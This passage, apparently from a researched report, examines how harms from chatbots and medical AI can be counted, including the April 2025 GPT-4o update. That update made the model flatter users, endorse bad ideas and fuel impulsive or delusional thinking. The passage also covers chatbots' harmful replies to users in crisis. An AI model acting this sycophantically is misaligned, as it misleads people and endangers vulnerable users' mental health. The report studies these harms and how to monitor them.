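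The researchers judged the notes on 38 patients to be compatible with a harmful effect of chatbot use. Eleven of these cases mainly involved delusions, six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders. Every other category had fewer than five. They also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for company or as a kind of talk therapy, and 20 who had used them for practical tasks.

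The team deliberately chose the weak word "compatible". Nobody knows how these patients would have fared without a chatbot. Dividing 38 by 53,974 gives 0.07%, but this isn't a harm rate. The 53,974 include people who had never used a chatbot, and the 38 leave out anyone who never mentioned one, since staff did not routinely ask. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, so a search of her therapist's notes would probably have missed the case.

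The number of notes mentioning chatbots rose over the study period, but this doesn't show that harm rose equally fast. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes. This is stimulated reporting in a clinical setting. He also thinks the study found only "the tip of the iceberg".

A US hospital search has the same weakness. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 people with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had apparently made their symptoms worse. For 17 of the 28, this was their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients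 whose notes mentioned harmless chatbot use. The difference is a useful clue about who may be vulnerable, but the groups are small and clinicians may ask more questions about a first episode.

Bergson and colleagues argue that their prevalence of 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's figures, which include 0.01% of messages, but theirs is a share of patients over more than three years. The Danish 0.07% equals OpenAI's figure for the share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, though most of the Danish cases did not mainly involve either. Both matches are coincidences, because the percentages have different denominators.

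### How incident databases collect cases

People who want to count harms from all chatbots, not just those in one company's or hospital's files, usually use an incident database, a collection of reported AI harms drawn mostly from news stories. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two best-known databases work.

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers, most of whom submit articles they happen to come across. When the team examined the database, it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Human editors had grouped the submissions into 1,460 incidents.

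The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is largely automatic. It receives clusters of articles from a news service and uses language models to identify incidents and hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident). It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so coverage of a family's lawsuit months after a death can be recorded as a second incident.

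These differences greatly affect any count. Jiao and colleagues assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

Automatic classification can also turn a cautious finding into a causal claim. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), the monitor's entry on the Danish study, combines 38 ambiguous cases into a single incident. It includes an AI-written explanation that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". Østergaard's team had written that its notes were not evidence of a causal effect.

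A more basic problem is that the databases record news about AI in general. Dai, Raji and colleagues argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026) that researchers can use them to tabulate news events, but not to describe how one product behaves. They propose collecting reports from a given system's users, as regulators do for vaccines, and know of no such public scheme in mainstream use for AI. Complaints on social media can expose a sudden, widespread fault, as they did after an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, but a fault may attract no attention if it affects few people or is uninteresting to read about.

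### Estimating harmful conversations

Mengesha and colleagues try to supply the missing exposure from public sources. They ask how many conversations a year fit a precise description: a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them. A "harmful conversation" in their sense is therefore a bad reply, whether or not anyone was hurt. They estimate the number in three steps:

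1. Start with ChatGPT's weekly users, take the 18% or so who are in the US, and scale up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gives 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. Assume that 0.15% of them have a conversation about suicide or self-harm each week, as in OpenAI's figures.
3. Multiply by the share of bad replies, based on OpenAI's tests of its successive default models: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

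| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | Down by 44% |

The team classifies this trend as "mitigating" because more people are exposed but each exposure is less dangerous. Counting only harmful conversations would have made chatbots look as if they were getting worse. When the team allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, the trend was mitigating in 59% of simulations and escalating in 10%. The rest were inconclusive.

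The method is a sensible way to separate use from danger, but neither trend here is based on observed harm. The 0.15% rate is fixed, so exposure triples only because the number of users does. The harmful share starts at 60% because the team assumed that figure for every month of 2024, and it then falls because OpenAI's test scores improved.

OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests are "not representative of average production traffic", because it chose the conversations for their difficulty. The true number of harmful conversations could therefore be far below 4 million. If real conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the tests in both years, the totals would fall to 240,000 and 400,000, but the trend would be unchanged. The trend would be distorted if the tests exaggerated the error rate by a different factor in each year. The assumed shares imply that bad replies became 87% less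 common between GPT-4o and the October version of GPT-5, while OpenAI's clinicians found a fall of only 52%. With the clinicians' figure, the harmful share would still have dropped in 2025, but by less.

The fixed 0.15% is doubtful too, because OpenAI measured it in late 2025 among users worldwide and the team applied it to Americans in early 2024. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis in which Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after May 2024. If people had been less likely to confide in chatbots before then, exposure more than tripled. This error matters less for the harmful share, because the team calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad replies.

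The weakest assumption is that every chatbot resembles ChatGPT. OpenAI's share of users fell from about 80% to about 60% over the two years, so by the end of 2025 about 40% of the estimated users were on services that had supplied no data. As of May 2026, Google had not published a comparable figure for Gemini, the second-largest service. Character.AI, which had 45 million monthly users worldwide in 2025, is popular with teenagers, and its personas tend to agree with them.

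The yearly totals don't show how much the estimates depend on whether other chatbots improved as OpenAI's did. Under the team's assumptions, there were about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 and about 29,000 a week in December 2025. The weekly number rose with the number of users until July 2025, then dropped when GPT-5 arrived. But if OpenAI's model improved as assumed while the chatbots serving the other 40% of users kept giving bad replies 60% of the time, the overall share of bad replies in December 2025 would be 29% instead of 8%. There would be about 105,000 harmful conversations a week, more than three times as many as in January 2024.

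Some evidence points against such a bleak scenario. In August 2026 Transluce, an independent evaluator, published the results of more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but they still sometimes struggled with roleplay and creative writing about suicide. The results support the assumption that other companies' models improved as well, but they are less reassuring about services built around roleplay.

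### A lower bound that jumped from 2 to 10,000

Mengesha and colleagues also use incident databases to set a minimum, reasoning that the true number of harms cannot be smaller than the number on record. They had a language model read the AI Incident Database and estimate how many harms each matching entry contained. It found two entries with two harms in total for 2024, and 12 entries with between 10,014 and 110,025 harms in total for 2025.

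Six of the 12 entries were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and three were safety tests in which a chatbot gave a harmful reply. The other three were composites, which are stories about a pattern rather than a single event. Two of the composites accounted for almost all of the increase. One was about chatbot personas apparently designed to promote harms such as suicide, and the other was OpenAI's statement on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

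OpenAI's statement therefore entered the database as an incident. It cannot support a minimum, because it gives the number of users in distress, not the number of bad replies. Including it also makes the minimum a poor check on the main estimate, which also uses OpenAI's figures. The team describes the two as "directionally consistent", but both draw on the same announcement, so they would tend to be consistent anyway.

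The team's search of the OECD monitor found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the team removed composites and duplicates by hand, one case remained from 2024 and three from 2025, with four people harmed in all. Four is a defensible minimum, but it gives almost no indication of the total, which might be in the millions.

### When every product in the comparison may be harmful

A public agency could try disproportionality analysis on chatbots. Suppose that it had collected 1,000 complaints about them:

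| | Self-harm | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| All other chatbots | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The proportional reporting ratio is (80/800) / (20/200) = 1, so product A is not flagged. The ratio would be 1 whether every chatbot doubled its users' risk of self-harm or none had any effect. This is because product A is compared with other chatbots that may share its fault, and a harm common to all of them cancels out. The problem is smaller in drug databases because they contain thousands of unrelated medicines.

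The agency could widen the comparator to include other software. Suppose it also held 9,000 complaints about shopping and map apps, 90 of them mentioning self-harm. Self-harm would then appear in 10% of product A's complaints and 1.2% of all the others, a ratio of 8.4. But people are more likely to tell a chatbot about their despair than a map app, so the ratio would be high even if chatbots were harmless. Semaglutide's results shifted in a similar way when researchers changed the comparator. A better comparator for chatbots might be other things that people turn to when distressed, such as crisis lines or online forums, if anyone collected complaints about those in the same way.

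The table also omits each product's share of users. Product A accounts for 80 of the 100 self-harm complaints. If it has 80% of all chatbot users, its users send in self-harm complaints at the average rate. If it has only 60%, they send them in 1.33 times as often as the average chatbot user. The proportional reporting ratio is 1 in both cases.

### Comparing shares of reports with shares of users

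*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) builds a test on this comparison, designed to find groups of people whom a single system harms more than others. An analyst needs to know each group's share of the system's users, but not the total number of users. The test raises an alarm when a group's share of reports exceeds β times its share of users, where β is a threshold the analyst picks.

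A group might be over-represented in the reports only because it complains more readily. The team therefore assumes that any group's ratio of reports to actual harms is at most b times the average ratio. If a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, its relative risk (its rate of harm divided by the average rate) is at least β/b.

Suppose teenagers make up 10% of a chatbot's users and 17.5% of its self-harm reports, so β is 1.75. If no group over-reports by more than 25%, b is 1.25, and teenagers' risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average. If teenagers or their parents might over-report by 75%, the bound falls to 1, and the reports no longer establish that teenagers' risk is above average.

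Reports arrive one at a time, and a regulator would want to check after each one. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every new report, will eventually raise a false alarm even when nothing is wrong. Sequential tests allow for this. The one that worked best for Dai and colleagues resembles a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on each report coming from the group. After each report, the gambler's money is multiplied by

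1 + λ(x − βμ)

where x is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if not, μ is the group's share of users, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. With μ = 10%, β = 2 and λ = 1, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.8 and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If the group sends 20% of the reports, the gambler breaks even on average.

In a game with no better than even odds, the chance of ever turning one dollar into 290 is at most 1 in 290, however long the game lasts. An analyst watching 29 groups can therefore raise an alarm at 290 dollars and keep the chance of any false alarm to at most 10%. If the group sends half of the reports, the money reaches 290 dollars after about 31 reports. The full method also adjusts the size of the bet as reports come in.

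Dai and colleagues tried the tests on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β set to 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were at greatest risk. The test used far less data than those studies, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. In 2021, somebody would first have had to notice a few cases and suspect myocarditis.

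Mortgages were harder because nobody collects complaints from rejected applicants in this form. The team simulated complaints using the 2019 records of 183,000 people whom three large US lenders had turned down. They wanted to find groups that lenders rejected unusually often despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. With 115 groups and β set to 1.2, the betting test needed an average of 403 to 638 reports, depending on who complained, and the first group it flagged had a true relative risk of about 1.7. With β set to 1.8, the test needed between 4,600 and 16,400 reports.

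A faster test, with β at 1.6, failed in a simulation where the applicants in the worst financial shape complained most. It raised its first alarm after an average of 271 reports, about groups whose true relative risk averaged only 1.05. The team was looking for relative risks of at least 1.2, so a threshold of 1.6 allowed for over-reporting by a third, but one group's ratio of reports to harms was 2.7 times the average.

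Chatbot harms could plausibly be over-reported on this scale. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* cites a review of 36 cases from the media in which severe outcomes appeared disproportionately among adolescents. Teenagers may be more vulnerable, or journalists may be more likely to write about a teenager's death, and that coverage may prompt other parents to come forward. A company that knows its users' ages could calculate β for teenagers, but it would still have to guess b.

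Monitoring relative risk would also miss a chatbot that harmed users of every age equally, because each age group's share of reports would match its share of users. Dai and colleagues show that the same data can put a lower bound on a group's absolute rate of harm, but only if the analyst knows how often harmed and unharmed people in the group file reports, relative to the average user. Without that information, an analyst would have to compare chatbot users with similar people who don't use chatbots, as the FDA did when it compared patients on GLP-1 drugs with patients on other diabetes medicines.

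## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a harm that came and went within days

Anyone who counts reports about a chatbot has to assume that the chatbot stays roughly the same while the reports come in. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the model flatter users and endorse bad ideas. Three days later the company began to withdraw the update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of what went wrong.

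Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, and in GPT-4o it went beyond compliments. In a longer account a few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It said such replies could put users' mental health at risk.

### How the update passed its tests

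OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Each score combines several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

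The thumbs reward is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward takes 1 point off a flattering reply and the thumbs reward adds 2. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the thumbs reward has 20%, the reply scores −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4, and training discourages it. Reducing the main reward's weight to 60% raises the score to −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2, so training encourages the reply.

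The update also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

Before release, OpenAI ran what it calls offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions without involving users. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

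OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing users who were given a new version with users who still had the old one. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred the replies of one candidate version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Flattery could improve all of these measures, so the test was poorly suited to catching it.

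Staff who specialise in ChatGPT's behaviour had doubts after talking to the model. OpenAI says some of them thought it felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team found the model too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released it anyway because the test users had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

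The developer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the numbers over the testers (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). The testers were right this time, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how often they have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless.

### The rollback

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential". Users noticed the problem quickly because the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations and anyone could recognise it.

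Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday, as The Decoder (2025) reported.

The extreme flattery lasted a few days, but a milder form probably continued after the rollback until GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Altman and other leaders had already received puzzling emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

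The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The article does not link these cases to particular versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress that spring, so it could not have counted such cases itself.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

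OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release, improve its A/B tests, and let volunteers try some updates early.

OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In the 25 April entry of its *Model Release Notes*, it had told users only that subtle changes made GPT-4o "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes".

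There is good evidence that OpenAI expanded its tests. Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it added simulated multi-turn conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, according to its safety report on the model. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.945 and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.992, where 1 is the best score.

Monitoring after release has also caught at least one bad update. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated tools detected an increase in flagged content. This worked because OpenAI already had a detector for that kind of content.

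OpenAI reported that it had reduced sycophancy in GPT-5. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for families, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns over long conversations. These results suggest that the model improved, but they cannot show how much of the improvement came from the new release process.

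OpenAI has only partly kept its promise about communication. A June 2025 note on ChatGPT's voice mode has a section on known limitations, but the short notes on five updates to the default model between January and May 2026 describe improvements and list no limitations. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned on its "Extended" setting. The release notes did not mention the error until OpenAI corrected it 25 days later, on 4 February.

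Outsiders cannot easily check whether behaviour problems now block launches, because the release notes cover only updates that reached users. The commercial pressure has not gone away. HH had done well on a measure closely related to daily active users, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

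### Eleven reports in three days

Suppose that in April 2025 a public agency had been collecting reports of one kind of serious harm from ChatGPT. Assume 500 million weekly users, one event per million users a week, and a report for 5% of events:

- 500 million users × 1 per million = 500 events a week
- 500 events × 5% = 25 reports a week
- 25 reports × 3/7 ≈ 11 reports in three days

Those 11 reports would represent about 214 events and would be the only evidence the agency received about a version that lasted three days.

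Suppose that 25 reports a week was the normal level and that the update doubled the risk. If every event happened and was reported immediately, the agency would receive about 21 reports in three days instead of 11. Chance alone would produce a count that high in fewer than one in 200 three-day periods. An agency watching only this kind of event might notice the increase, but one watching hundreds of kinds would often see similar jumps by chance.

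If the harm takes three weeks to surface, the extra 11 reports arrive in mid-May, when everyone is using GG again. An agency that sorted reports by date would blame GG. If the delays vary and the extra reports are spread over three weeks, they add to about 75 ordinary ones. The standard deviation of a three-week total is about 9, so an increase of 11 would not stand out.

The April version was unusually short-lived, but ChatGPT's default models often change before a three-week delay has passed for most users. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly its first year. Its release notes and announcements, along with news coverage, show at least nine changes in 2026 to the models behind ordinary chats. The sources are the model notes, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and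 Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026) and, for the November change, MacRumors (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Change | Days since previous change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | New personality instructions for GPT-5.2 Instant | |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant updated | 19 |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant released | 21 |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant updated | 13 |
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant becomes the default | 50 |
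| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant updated | 23 |
| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Sol updated for paying users; free users start moving to GPT-5.6 Luna | 70 |
| 7 October | GPT-6 Sol for paying users; GPT-6 Luna for free users from the next day | 62 |
| 23 November | GPT-6.2 Sol arrives in ordinary chats | 47 |

The average gap between versions is 38 days. If use is steady and harm takes 21 days to appear, only harm from a version's first 17 days appears before the next version replaces it. The other 55% of the harm appears after the replacement, even if everyone reports it immediately.

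### Why reports are hard to match to a version

Users usually cannot name the version that harmed them. Someone who complained about "GPT-4o" in May 2025 could have meant HH, GG or an earlier version, and OpenAI used the names HH and GG only internally. Users could report the date and time of the conversation, which would help identify the version if everyone received each update at once.

In practice, versions overlap because paying and free users often have different models and companies release updates in stages. Suppose a new version doubles the risk but has reached 10% of users. Total reports then rise by only 10%, from 25 a week to 27.5. An agency that didn't know who had the new version would have little chance of spotting the increase.

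Even a company can struggle to separate overlapping changes. In March and April 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had become worse. The company eventually traced the complaints to three changes, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains:

- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
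- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short, which made the code worse. It removed this on 20 April.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not easily tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not initially reproduce the problems. Something similar had happened in August and September 2025, when three overlapping infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's replies, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). At the worst point, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

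Harm can also carry over from one version to the next. A chatbot writes each reply using the earlier conversation as input, so flattery from an old version can influence a new one. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models on 11 March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. A chatbot's memory feature can also carry material between separate conversations. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

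Users' beliefs can also outlast a version of the model. ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and a rollback does not undo a belief like that. For some users in the New York Times investigation, the effects lasted weeks or months. If such a user is hospitalised in June after conversations in April and May, it may be impossible to attribute the harm to a single version.

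The comparison group changes too. Suppose 2% of the reports about one chatbot involve delusions, as do 2% of the reports about its rivals, so the proportional reporting ratio is 1. If the rivals improve and their share falls to 1%, the ratio rises to 2 although the first chatbot has not changed. Comparing a chatbot with its own previous version avoids this problem, but comparing HH with GG would have understated the harm from HH because GG was sycophantic too.

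### What companies can measure for themselves

A chatbot company may not need to rely on such reports, because it can log which version wrote every reply and it knows how many people used each version.

A company can also choose at random who gets an update first. If the groups with and without the update are large enough, they differ systematically only in whether they have it, so a difference in harm is good evidence that the update caused it. Drug regulators rarely have this advantage once a medicine is on sale, because doctors and patients decide who takes it.

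A randomised rollout could easily have caught the sycophancy of April 2025 if OpenAI had measured sycophancy. If the update raised the share of flattering replies from 10% to 20%, for example, about 200 replies from each version would usually be enough to reveal the difference. An automated grader could check them in minutes.

Rare harms are much harder to catch. Suppose OpenAI had given the update to 1% of its 500 million weekly users and compared them with another 1% who kept the old version. If serious events occurred at a weekly rate of one per million users in the old group and two per million in the new one, a week of testing would record about 5 events in the old group and 10 in the new one. Even if the versions were equally safe, the new group would have at least 10 of the 15 events about 15% of the time by chance. Giving the update to half of all users would make the difference unmistakable,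 at about 250 events against 500, but would expose 250 million people to the update. The company could instead run the small test for ten weeks, though at the 2026 pace of releases it would probably have replaced the model by then.

These calculations also assume the company sees every event. Its logs record what users type, so they may contain signs of distress but usually not a hospital admission or a suicide. Counting those would require linking chat records to medical records, which raises serious privacy problems.

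Short A/B tests can also make a slow harm look like a success. A user who comes back every day may find the chatbot useful or may be growing dependent on it, and a week of data is not enough to tell which. Averages can hide harm to a small group. If 99.9% of users enjoy a friendlier model and 0.1% become more delusional, the average rating still goes up.

One remedy is to keep a small, randomly chosen group on the old version for several months after everyone else has switched. Leaving an old model available does not achieve this. OpenAI offered GPT-4o alongside newer models until 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it daily, according to Fortune (2026). Those users had chosen it, many because they were fond of it, so comparing them with everyone else would have mixed the model's effects with differences between the people.

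OpenAI has since begun to measure harmful replies directly in its experiments. In offline tests, GPT-5.3 Instant appeared worse than its predecessors in some safety categories, but an experiment with users found no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy. As in April 2025, the company gave more weight to results from users than to a warning from another source, but this time it had measured the harm in question.

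Outsiders have little access to any of this. OpenAI needed nobody's approval for the April update and did not have to publish its A/B results, whereas makers of medical devices can agree on some future changes with a regulator in advance. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company in June 2026 for records on sycophancy, user retention and other matters. A subpoena can require a company to hand over internal test results, but this one came almost 14 months after the update.

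Users can sometimes investigate with their own records. During the Claude Code episode, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 uses of software tools by Claude. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's explanation did not confirm all of her claims, but it closely matched the symptoms she reported, according to InfoQ (2026). She could measure the change in behaviour because her files recorded what the assistant did at each step. To measure harm to people in the same way, a researcher would need conversations from many users and information about what happened to them afterwards.

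## Medical AI devices and other health products that change after approval

Hospitals often have records of both what the software predicted and what then happened to the patient, while outsiders studying chatbots lack comparable records. Regulators already collect adverse event reports on medical AI, much as they do for drugs. In the US, these reports go into MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), a public FDA database.

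Manufacturers must report any death or serious injury that their device may have caused, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days, or five when the company has to act to prevent serious harm to the public. Importers and hospitals also have reporting duties, but individual doctors can choose whether to report.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found only 943 reports in MAUDE from 2010 to 2023 for 823 AI devices. Two products accounted for 594 of them: a machine that identifies microbes (319) and a blood glucose monitor with a phone app (275). That leaves 349 reports for all the others, so more than half of the devices probably had none.

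In the paper's table, the four product categories with the most reports account for 776 reports, or 82%. This contradicts the paper's claim that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Even 82% is concentrated enough to spoil a disproportionality analysis of AI devices, which would mostly compare each device with a microbe identifier and a glucose monitor.

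MAUDE does not record how often people use a device, so its report counts cannot be converted into rates. The two products with the most reports may simply have makers who report diligently. A platform that relays alarms from heart monitors had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the right staff, a fault that could kill a patient.

The reports were also incomplete. All 943 lacked the location of the event, which matters for AI because a device may work well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients. The date was missing from 32% of reports, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. MAUDE listed two deaths, and both reports indicated that the device was not involved.

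### Why a wrong answer seldom counts as a malfunction

About 91% of the reports were filed as malfunctions, but Babic and colleagues argue that most problems with AI do not fit that category. If software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the software may still be working correctly, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated, but no single patient's report would show this.

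The same applies to software that makes more mistakes with one ethnic group than another. Doctors who find a tool useless may ignore it, which gives nobody a reason to file a report. Even a device that works as intended can leave doctors less skilled when they work without it, as researchers suspect has happened to some endoscopists.

This problem is worse for chatbots. The fault in GPT-4o in April 2025 was how often it gave flattering replies, any one of which was unremarkable. A public database of chatbot complaints modelled on MAUDE would probably collect reports of outages and shocking individual conversations but miss a shift in the average reply.

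Recalls suggest that MAUDE misses serious problems even when the faults are ordinary. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices and found that companies had recalled 43, typically about 15 months after authorisation. For 22 of the 43, the team found no matching report in MAUDE and no safety notice from any of 18 European countries, though they may have missed some because they matched devices by name.

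### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which came with Epic's records software and had not gone through FDA review.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a comparison of the model's scores with patient outcomes at their own hospital. According to the summary in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases at a standard alert threshold, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. For every 100 patients who developed sepsis, the model missed 67 and raised about 240 false alarms.

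This was hard for doctors and nurses to notice on the ward. A patient the model missed looked like any other who had deteriorated unexpectedly, and staff are used to false alarms. The failure became clear only three years after release, when someone compared thousands of scores with patients' outcomes. One likely cause was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it was partly detecting that a doctor already suspected an infection.

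In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. They measured the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The new version did better at all four health systems, with results of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But when the new version was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct.

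The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's setting could therefore miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts. The result also depends on how predictions are counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that the new version scored 0.86 when judged once per hospital stay, but 0.62 when judged on each prediction. On the second measure, it produced about 24 false alerts for every true one.

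Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study reported its failure. Their test of the second version appeared more than three years after that version's release. At ChatGPT's 2026 pace of one change every 38 days, a chatbot would change about 30 times before a comparable outside study appeared.

The Michigan method would work for a general-purpose model wherever later events show whether its answer was right, such as when a chatbot tells people whether to go to hospital. It is harder to apply to advice about a marriage or a career, because there is no agreed correct answer and usually no record of the outcome.

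### Batch numbers

Biological medicines, such as vaccines and antibody treatments, come from living cells and vary slightly from batch to batch. One bad batch can hurt people while the rest of the product is fine. European rules therefore call for reports on these medicines to include the brand name and batch number, so that analysts can sort the reports by batch.

People who report a reaction to a biological medicine usually leave out the batch number, which may be because they never saw the vial. Vermeer and colleagues, in *Traceability of biopharmaceuticals in spontaneous reporting systems* (2013), found the number in about a quarter of the FDA's reports on these medicines and in fewer than one in ten of the European reports.

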